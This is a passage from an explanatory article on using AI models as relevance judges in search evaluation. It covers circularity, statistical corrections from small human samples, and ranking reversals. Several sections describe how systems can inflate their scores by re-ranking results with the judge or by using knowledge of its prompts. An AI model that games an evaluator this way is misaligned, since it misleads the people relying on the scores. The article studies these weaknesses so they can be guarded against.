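| NearExact | Fully satisfies the intent, with minor differences such as brand or a different shade of the same colour |
| PartialMatch | Same product type and use, but colour, style, size or material can differ |
| Irrelevant | Different product type or use, or meant for another age group or gender |

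If the query asks for a red product, the prompt's examples label a crimson version NearExact and a green version PartialMatch. The paper's introduction seems to use a looser standard, because it calls a beige version of a grey velvet sofa "a strong near match", which would be a PartialMatch under the prompt. If the researchers use the labels inconsistently, customers may also interpret them differently from the judge.

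### Why the four-level test favours four-level training

Gupta and colleagues trained the search model three times on the same pairs, once each with two, three and four relevance levels. They tested each version on queries and products that Gemini 2.5 Pro had also labelled with four levels.

| Training labels | nDCG@10, similarity queries | nDCG@10, modifier queries |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.870 | 0.838 |
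| Three levels | 0.878 | 0.845 |
| Four levels | 0.913 | 0.888 |

They conclude that finer labels improve the ranking. The test was bound to favour four levels to some extent, because it gives 3 points for an Exact product, 2 for NearExact, 1 for PartialMatch and 0 for Irrelevant, and only the four-level version learned to separate all of these. The three-level version treated NearExact and PartialMatch as equal, and the two-level version had even less information.

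An invented query shows how this affects nDCG. Suppose that it has 5 Exact, 25 NearExact, 120 PartialMatch and 50 Irrelevant products, which is close to the average for Walmart's modifier queries. Suppose also that each version learns its training labels perfectly but orders products with the same label at random. With the usual discount of log₂(position + 1), the average scores would be:

| Training labels | Average nDCG@10 on a four-level test |
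|---|---|
| Four levels | 1.00 |
| Three levels, with NearExact and PartialMatch merged | 0.89 |
| Two levels, with only Exact relevant | 0.85 |
| Two levels, with Exact and NearExact relevant | 0.82 |
| Two levels, with all but Irrelevant relevant | 0.47 |

Every version in this example learned its labels perfectly, so the scores differ only because the test rewards distinctions that the training labels left out. If the test counted Exact and NearExact as relevant and everything else as non-relevant, the four-level version and the two-level version with the same cut would both score 1. A real search model also orders products within a level by how similar they look, so the actual gaps are smaller. The position of the cut matters a great deal, but the paper doesn't give it for the two-level version.

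This effect would also occur with human labels, and it isn't necessarily a flaw, since customers may well prefer an exact match to a near one. Using Gemini for both training and testing adds a more serious problem, as in the Pinterest case. The search model can learn Gemini's mistakes, and Gemini's test labels will then count those mistakes as correct. Training on four levels passes on more of Gemini's distinctions, right or wrong.

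The paper gives no kappa and no sample of labels checked by people, so it doesn't show how often Gemini's distinctions are wrong. The system already handles part of Walmart's visual search traffic, but the paper doesn't report whether it changed clicks or purchases. The comparison of two, three and four levels therefore shows that a search model can learn Gemini's finer distinctions, but it doesn't show that customers get better results.

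### Public benchmarks with fixed targets

Gupta and colleagues also used two public benchmarks whose correct answers don't come from Gemini. In one of them, Street2Shop, the query is a photograph of clothing worn in the street, and the target is the matching shop product. The table shows recall in the first five results for three existing search models, before and after training on Walmart's four-level labels. The figures for Walmart's test cover fashion similarity queries, with Exact and NearExact products counted as relevant.

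| Search model | Walmart's test, before / after | Street2Shop, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| FashionCLIP | 39.9% / 43.5% | 50.8% / 52.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 51.6% / 55.5% | 67.4% / 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 59.6% / 66.2% | 77.2% / 78.9% |

All three models improved on both tests, so the benefit of training on Gemini's labels went beyond matching Gemini's own preferences. The average gain was 4.7 points on Walmart's test and 2.1 on Street2Shop. Circularity could explain part of the difference, but so could the tests' different photographs and methods of calculating recall.

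The two best systems also changed order. Walmart's own model, based on Google's PaliGemma2, beat the retrained Qwen model on Walmart's test (67.5% to 66.2%) but trailed it slightly on Street2Shop (78.2% to 78.9%). Gemini is also a Google model, but one small reversal isn't enough to show that their shared developer caused the difference.

On FashionIQ, where the query combines a photograph with a requested change, Walmart's model reached an average recall of 67.0%, while the best earlier system in the comparison reached 66.4%. Walmart's model was further trained on FashionIQ examples, and the two systems use different underlying models, so the result gives little information about Gemini's labels.

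Neither benchmark included the versions trained on two or three levels. Running all three versions on Street2Shop would be a simple test of whether the advantage of four levels extends beyond Gemini's own test labels.

### The judge as the last ranking step

A system can exploit a judge's labels without training on them, by running the judge on its own results and putting the items with the highest grades first. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, base their main objection to automatic labels on this possibility. They argue that grading a passage and ranking it are the same task for a model, so a judge is another ranking method. If developers may use any automatic method, the best way to score well is to use the judge.

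At TREC's 2024 RAG track, Clarke's team demonstrated the risk of grading a system with a related judge. For a run called uwc1, they pooled the top 20 passages from 15 earlier runs and had GPT-4o grade them, then used a language model to compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under human labels.

This technique can also improve a system. Another of their runs, uwc2, used a model's grades to re-rank the organisers' baseline, which raised it from seventh to third place under UMBRELA's labels and from ninth to fourth under the human labels. A higher score from a related judge can therefore reflect a real improvement, inflated grading, or both.

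Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using the judge in this way by re-ranking all the submitted runs with the same UMBRELA labels that the track used for scoring. The table shows Kendall's tau between the system rankings under human and automatic labels.

| Systems compared | Original runs | After re-ranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

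After re-ranking, twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 under the human ones. Re-ranking improved the systems' scores under both sets of labels, but by much less under the human ones.

The simulation is close to a worst case, because the systems used the exact labels on which they were later graded. A team that ran UMBRELA itself might get slightly different labels. Re-ranking also makes systems more alike, and 27 human-judged queries are too few to order similar systems reliably. Tau fell to −0.40 among the best five systems, but they form only ten pairs, seven of which were in the opposite order. Among the best 15 or 20 systems, most of the disagreement existed before re-ranking, so circularity can't be its main cause.

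The overall rankings still agree closely. Clarke and Dietz themselves found a tau of 0.84 for the best 60 original runs, which confirms much of what Upadhyay and colleagues had reported. Rahmani and colleagues similarly conclude that bias in model-made collections matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons between systems. These findings are good evidence for using automatic labels to compare the systems submitted in 2024, few of which contained a judge. The evidence is weaker for new systems, because developers now use judges to rank results, and teams usually need to compare a few good systems rather than separate good ones from bad ones.

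Using the judge's prompt with a different model doesn't guarantee a high score. The 2026 DM-Lab system kept a document only if at least one of two models, using the UMBRELA prompt, graded it 2 or higher. The official evaluation also counted documents as relevant if UMBRELA graded them 2 or higher, but only 45.5% of the documents the system submitted met that threshold. One reason may be that DM-Lab's models were lenient. In development, Ministral gave at least a 2 to 75.9% of the pooled documents, compared with 49.4% for GPT-5.5.

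The track also measured how many important facts the retrieved documents contained. On 25 topics, DM-Lab scored 0.910 when people assessed this and 0.687 when the assessment was automatic. The automatic score was not inflated here, but results for one system can't show whether automatic evaluation favoured it over others.

### Keeping the judge and the system apart

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from another model family. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating written reports, uses Claude and Llama in separate roles for this reason. This reduces the risk, but models from different families can still share biases, as monoT5 and RankLLaMA did. Using several judges helps only if their biases differ. In the test by Awuni and colleagues, the choice of judges for the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel balanced by family.

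Organisers can also keep parts of the test secret. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that could score almost perfectly when it had access to the judge's prompts or the list of facts a good report should contain. They recommend blind evaluation and varied methods, and suggest safeguards such as judge models that developers can't use and hidden lists of facts. A list that people wrote without a model's help is harder for a system to reproduce.

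A stronger design also includes a score that doesn't depend on a model judge. *MMShopBench* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 289 conversations between customers and a shopping assistant, each with at least one image. Annotators with e-commerce experience recorded what the customer wanted, which attributes the product must have, and one or more products that meet the request. The tested systems see the conversation but not these annotations, and search a fixed catalogue of 100,000 products.

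The benchmark scores results in two ways. In the first, GPT-5.5 reads the conversation, the human-written requirements and the product's images and details, then gives a yes/no decision. It must answer no if the product lacks any required attribute or the evidence is insufficient. The second score, ID@k, checks whether any of the first k products is on the human-verified list, and needs no model judge. None of the systems tested uses an OpenAI model, and the training examples came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the judge is separate from both the systems and their training.

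Having two scores is useful for testing changes that might raise the judge's score without improving the results. Hao and colleagues added a step in which each shopping model checks its own candidates against the customer's request before making its final choice. This step could have that effect because it resembles the judge's task.

| Shopping model | Judge's score for the first three products, before / after | ID@3, before / after |
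|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 49.5% / 65.4% | 41.5% / 51.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, trained for the task | 61.9% / 67.5% | 50.2% / 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.4% / 72.0% | 57.4% / 59.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2% / 73.4% | 61.6% / 64.0% |

ID@3 rose for all four models, so the extra step found more of the products that people had chosen. The judge's score rose more, especially for Claude. Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to suitable products missing from the human list. That is plausible because the annotators couldn't check all 100,000 products, but the judge and the shopping models could also be making the same mistakes. The smaller Qwen model's final scores differ by about 39 conversations, few enough for people to check the accepted products by hand.

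The judge can make mistakes even when it has the human-written requirements. The untrained Qwen3.5-27B had an ID@3 of 11.4% but a judge's score of 10.7%, so GPT-5.5, the judge, must have rejected a human-verified product in at least two conversations. Hao and colleagues don't report how often the judge agrees with people.

A judge's relation to a system can also matter when the judge only fills gaps in human labels. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* advises against filling gaps this way and recommends using the same judge for every system in a comparison. If a new system used a Gemini model to rank articles in the medical collection that Pires and colleagues expanded, its score would depend largely on labels from a related judge, while the scores of the 2013 systems would depend more on human labels.

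## Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A judge from an unrelated model family can still be too generous or too strict. If people label a small random sample of results that the judge has also labelled, a team can measure this error and remove it from the judge's average. The method corrects averages, such as the share of relevant results or a system's mean score, but doesn't change individual labels.

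### The judge's average plus a correction

Survey statisticians know the basic method as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, built a general framework on it for predictions from any machine-learning model. The judge labels a large set of N results. For a separate random sample of n results from the same searches, the team collects both human labels (h) and the judge's labels (j). Then:

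corrected average = mean of j over the N results + mean of (h − j) over the n results

standard error = √(s²(h − j) / n + s²(j) / N)

Here s² is the variance across results. The corrected average is unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as both sets come from the same population and the judge didn't learn from the human labels. When N is large, the standard error depends mostly on how much the gap between the human and judge grades varies. Correcting a judge that graded every result one level too high would take very few human labels, because the gap would always be the same.

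In an invented example, a judge marks 62% of 10,000 image results as relevant. People and the judge then both label another 200 results, chosen at random.

| | Judge: relevant | Judge: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: relevant | 92 (46%) | 4 (2%) | 96 (48%) |
| Human: not relevant | 28 (14%) | 76 (38%) | 104 (52%) |
| Total | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) | 200 |

The false positives are 14% of all 200 results and the false negatives are 2%, so the human rate is 12 points below the judge's. The corrected rate is 62% − 12% = 50%.

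For each result, the human label minus the judge's label, h − j, is −1 for a false positive, +1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise. The variance of h − j is 0.14 + 0.02 − 0.12² = 0.1456, and the variance of the judge's labels on the large set is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore √(0.1456/200 + 0.2356/10,000) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. Using only the 200 human labels, the standard error would be √(0.48 × 0.52/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

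Reaching 2.7 points with human labels alone would take about 330 labeled results. The calculation assumes that the 200 results are independent, which they are not if they come from 20 queries with ten results each. A team that samples whole queries should compute one score per query and use numbers of queries, not results, for n and N.

### How much weight to give the judge

The correction can also make an estimate worse. If people find half of the results relevant, their labels have a variance of 0.25, and a judge that disagrees with them on more than about a quarter of the results can add more noise than it removes. This limit is much lower when relevant results are rare.

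Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight, λ, on the judge's labels:

corrected average = mean of h over the n results + λ × (mean of j over N − mean of j over n)

With λ = 1 this is the first formula, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the judge's labels. The best λ is the covariance of h and j divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of j, which is about 0.70 in the example.

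| Estimate | Relevant results | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | 0.5 points | 61% to 63% |
| 200 human labels alone | 48% | 3.5 points | 41% to 55% |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 50% | 2.7 points | 45% to 55% |
| Corrected, λ = 0.70 | 49.4% | 2.5 points | 44% to 54% |

The interval from the judge's labels alone is the narrowest and the most misleading, because it accounts only for random error. With the best weight λ, the corrected estimate is essentially never less precise than an estimate from human labels alone, but a very small human sample gives only a rough value for λ.

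An early test on search data shows why the weight matters. In *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024) used the version without the weight and took FLAN-UL2 as the judge. On passages from TREC's Deep Learning tracks, this method needed fewer than 20 human-labelled queries for its 95% intervals to contain the true score as often as they should, while an ordinary method that used only human labels needed at least 40. But the corrected intervals were wider than those from human labels alone.

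According to Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and judge when the best weight is used and N is very large. In the example, the correlation is 0.70, so the saving is about 49%.

For yes/no labels, this correlation is the Matthews correlation coefficient, so the values for Wayfair's judge would correspond to savings of about 61% for category relevance and 77% for visual similarity. Savings on ordinary searches could differ, because Wayfair's test emphasised difficult pairs.

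### Grades as numbers

The same formulas work for grades once each level has a numerical value. The earlier invented table of 100 images, graded 0, 1 or 2 by a person and a judge, gives these savings:

| What the team wants to estimate | Correlation of human and judge | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade, levels worth 0, 1 and 2 | 0.68 | 47% |
| Average gain, levels worth 0, 1 and 3 | 0.71 | 50% |
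| Share of images graded 1 or 2 | 0.53 | 28% |
| Share of images graded 2 | 0.66 | 44% |

The saving is smallest for the cutoff at grade 1 because most of this judge's overrating moves results across that cutoff. A judge that helps estimate an average grade can therefore help much less with a match rate calculated from the same grades.

Some models also output a probability for each grade, which gives a finer estimate than the most likely grade alone. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 to grades 0 to 3, which have gains of 0, 1, 3 and 7. The expected gain is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 3.5, whereas the most likely grade, 2, has a gain of 3. Oosterhuis and colleagues calculate expected gains in this way, weight them by position to get a DCG for each query, and correct the average DCG.

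For DCG or precision, people need to label only the top results of each sampled query. nDCG takes more work because its ideal ranking also depends on items that the system ranked lower or missed.

### PRECISE at Amazon

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) applies the correction to an Amazon product search used by resellers in India, who often mix Hindi and English in their queries. A language model rewrote these queries in English, and the team had only a few days before launch to find out whether this improved the results.

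The main judges were Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, which read product details as text. The prompt asked for written reasoning and then "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Products that met only some of the customer's criteria counted as relevant, but complementary products didn't. The judge then rated its confidence with one of six phrases, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". The researchers mapped these phrases to numbers from 0.5 to 1 and subtracted the number from 1 if the answer was "Irrelevant". This turned the binary answer into a graded probability of relevance, which the correction used.

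People and judges label individual products, but precision at K is a score for a whole query. Listing every possible set of relevant products in a catalogue of millions would be impossible, so PRECISE uses only the top K results. With K = 4, there are 16 combinations of relevant and irrelevant results. The method multiplies the four products' probabilities to get the probability of each combination, then uses these probabilities to average the precision over all 16.

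Expected precision can be calculated more simply, as the average of the K probabilities. If these are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the expected precision is 0.6. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) lists as a limitation that the method treats each product's relevance as independent of the others'. This doesn't affect expected precision, but it would matter for scores such as reciprocal rank. Divekar has tested the extension only on precision.

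The public test used ESCI, a set of shopping queries with human labels. With 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 judged by a model, the researchers estimated precision at 4:

| Labels used | Standard error, in points | Cost of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 human-labelled queries | 4.45 | none |
| The same plus Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | $946 |
| The same plus Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | $79 |

Sonnet reduced the standard error by 21%, so 30 labelled queries gave about the same precision as 48 would without it. This figure is uncertain because another table in the paper gives a standard error of 4.45 for Sonnet with the same 60,000 queries, which would be no improvement, and 3.45 with only 300. More judged queries shouldn't increase the error. The test was also easier than real product search, because the researchers dropped all products with the middle labels "Substitute" and "Complement".

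Another weakness is that the same labelled queries served first to calibrate the judge's probabilities and then to correct its average. This can make the judge look more accurate on those queries than it is on others. Using a separate part of the sample for each step would avoid this.

In production, experts spent two hours labelling 100 queries, and Sonnet judged another 8,400. The team compared the existing search with two ways of rewriting queries:

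| Precision at 4 | Existing search | Rewriting 1 | Rewriting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, partial matches irrelevant | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge's yes/no labels alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Corrected, partial matches irrelevant | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Corrected, partial matches relevant | 89.5% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

Both corrected rows used the same judge with the same prompt, but changing the human definition of relevance raised the corrected precision of the existing search from 55.3% to 89.5%. The correction moves the judge's average towards the human assessors' standard, so a team has to settle that standard first.

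In a later experiment with customers, daily sales rose by 4.07% with the first kind of rewriting and by 1.74% with the second. Divekar and Majumder conclude that PRECISE had correctly identified the better one, but the evidence for this is weak. They report precision at 1, 2 and 4 under both definitions, and the corrected scores are higher for the first kind in only three of the six comparisons. Scores from the 100 human-labelled queries alone are higher for it in all six. Both methods scored each kind of rewriting above no rewriting, and whether to rewrite at all was the more important decision for the launch.

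### Intervals for a single grade

Conformal prediction estimates how far off the judge's grade for a single image may be, which a corrected average can't do. It puts an interval around each grade. In its simplest form, a team collects items with human grades and measures how far the judge's grade is from the human grade on each item. If 90% of these errors are at most 1.5 levels, the interval for a new item is the judge's grade plus or minus 1.5. The exact method uses a slightly higher cutoff to allow for the limited sample. If new items resemble the old ones, about 90% of the intervals will contain the human grade.

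Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, tested such intervals on VLM judges. Their main method trains a small network on the probabilities the judge gives each grade, so the interval's width can vary by item. They used answers to questions about images in 14 visual tasks from the collection behind Chen and colleagues' test, and a separate set of image captions. The table shows the results for LLaVA-Critic-7B, an open model trained to judge.

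| | Answers in 14 visual tasks | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 5,717 | 8,726 |
| Human grade, 1 to 5 | One annotator | Average of several annotators |
| Exact agreement | 32.2% | 80.9% |
| Within one level | 75.1% | 95.4% |
| Average width of 90% interval, in levels | 3.05 | 0.68 |

When Kumar and colleagues extended the intervals to whole grades, 69% of those for the 14 tasks were wider than three levels. On a scale from 1 to 5, a whole-grade interval that wide must include every grade.

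Kumar and colleagues attribute the narrower intervals for captions to the clearer task and the cleaner human labels. The mix of grades probably helped too. The judge gave the same grade as people to 99.6% of the captions with a human grade of 1, but to at most 64% of those with any other grade. The overall agreement of 80.9% therefore implies that nearly half or more of the captions had a human grade of 1. The judge was still unreliable in the middle of the scale, where it gave a 1 to 74% of the captions that people graded 2.

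On the 14 tasks, the judge also compressed the grading scale. Answers that people graded 1 received 2.7 from the judge on average, and those they graded 5 received 4.3, so a four-level gap in the human grades shrank to about 1.5. Random error at the two ends of the scale explains some of this compression.

The 90% guarantee holds on average over all items, not for each grade. Before being extended to whole grades, the intervals contained the human grade for only 53% of the answers that people had graded 1. A search team that mainly wants to catch useless results should therefore check the intervals for those results separately.

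The "can rank" part of the title refers to tasks such as questions about charts. On these questions, the judge's correlation with people was 0.51, which is only moderate but was the highest of the 14 tasks. The average interval was still 3.08 levels wide. The two measures can also diverge because of how people grade. If they give nearly every answer a 4, it is easy to get a narrow interval without a high correlation.

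For search, these results suggest that a judge's grade for a single image, such as 4 out of 5, shouldn't be treated as fact. None of the items were search results, and a relevance prompt with clear definitions might produce more reliable grades. But a shop that hides every product graded below 3, for example, relies on single grades, so it could hide good products even if the average grade were correct.

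### The same bias for every system

A team that only wants to know which search system is better may not need a correction. If the judge raises every system's score by the same number of points, or by the same percentage, the ranking doesn't change.

In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4.1 to grade, on a scale from 0 to 2, a pool of documents returned by a first group of systems. When a new system is added, GPT-4.1 grades only the documents that aren't yet in the pool. The researchers tested 11 systems on four collections with human labels. In one of these collections, a multimodal model had turned the tables and figures into text.

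| Collection | Change in nDCG@10 under the judge's labels: mean (range) | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance questions) | +51% (+29% to +74%) | 49 of 55 |
| TREC-COVID | 0% (−18% to +9%) | 43 of 55 |
| Natural Questions | +17% (+2% to +46%) | 50 of 55 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | +43% (+29% to +76%) | 49 of 55 |

On FiQA the judge raised scores by half on average, yet it kept 89% of the system pairs in order. The bias varied too much between systems for Nelson and colleagues' description of it as approximately uniform to be generally true. TREC-COVID had the smallest spread in bias but also the most reversed pairs. Whether a pair stays in order depends on how the difference in bias compares with the true gap between the two systems, and good systems often have similar scores.

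They also argue that most reversals don't matter, because the order of those pairs is uncertain even under the human labels. Their test is lenient. A pair counts as uncertain if its order changes in more than 5% of random resamples of the queries, so a pair that keeps the same order in 94% of resamples still qualifies.

### A bias that reverses the order

On Natural Questions, the judge's labels raised the score of one embedding-based system, Nomic v2, by 1.9% and that of the word-matching method BM25 by 46.4%. Suppose that two systems with these biases have true scores of 0.50 and 0.40:

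| | Nomic v2 | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented true nDCG | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| With a uniform bias of +17.4% | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| With each system's measured bias | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The uniform bias leaves the better system ahead, but the measured biases reverse the order. BM25 would rank higher whenever its true score was more than about 70% of the other system's. Some of the measured bias may come from the human labels, which list only about one relevant passage per query, so BM25 could have found other relevant passages that nobody had labelled.

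Oosterhuis and colleagues ranked the same passages in several ways and scored each ranking with human labels and with FLAN-UL2's labels. Their data contain an actual reversal, in an extreme case of circularity.

| Ranking | DCG@10, human labels | DCG@10, FLAN-UL2's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 8.25 | 12.93 | +4.68 |
| By the language model | 12.81 | 23.73 | +10.92 |
| By the human labels | 19.00 | 17.44 | −1.56 |

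Each system needs its own correction. One measured on BM25 alone wouldn't help, because subtracting 4.68 from every score leaves the language model's ranking at 19.05 and the human one at 12.76, which is still the wrong order.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the same problem for another common correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It rearranges the earlier formula for measured precision, in which t and f are the shares of relevant and non-relevant items that the judge accepts:

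true share = (measured share − f) / (t − f)

In the example with 200 labels, t is 0.958 and f is 0.269, so the estimate is (0.62 − 0.269) / 0.689 = 51%, close to the 50% found before. A team can save labels by measuring t and f once and reusing them for every system, but this is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Dividing by t − f also magnifies errors. If t − f is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the measured share becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

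Fiedler tested this on two language models' answers to exam questions. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, t − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same correction for both models in this subject ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each system, with its uncertainty, before relying on a shared correction.

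Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by correcting the difference between two systems. People and the judge score both systems' outputs for the same inputs, and h and j in the formula become the differences between the two systems' scores. How much human labelling this saves depends on how well the judge's differences correlate with the human ones. A judge that only distinguishes easy queries from hard ones could correlate well with people on each system's scores and still help little here. Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation, not search.

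Reliable comparisons still need many human labels. Suppose a judge like the one in the yes/no example labels the results of two systems, and people label a separate sample for each system. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, using the same standard as Pinterest, a team would need about 1,100 human labels per system with the simple correction and about 1,600 without the judge. Labelling both systems' results for the same queries would usually reduce both numbers.
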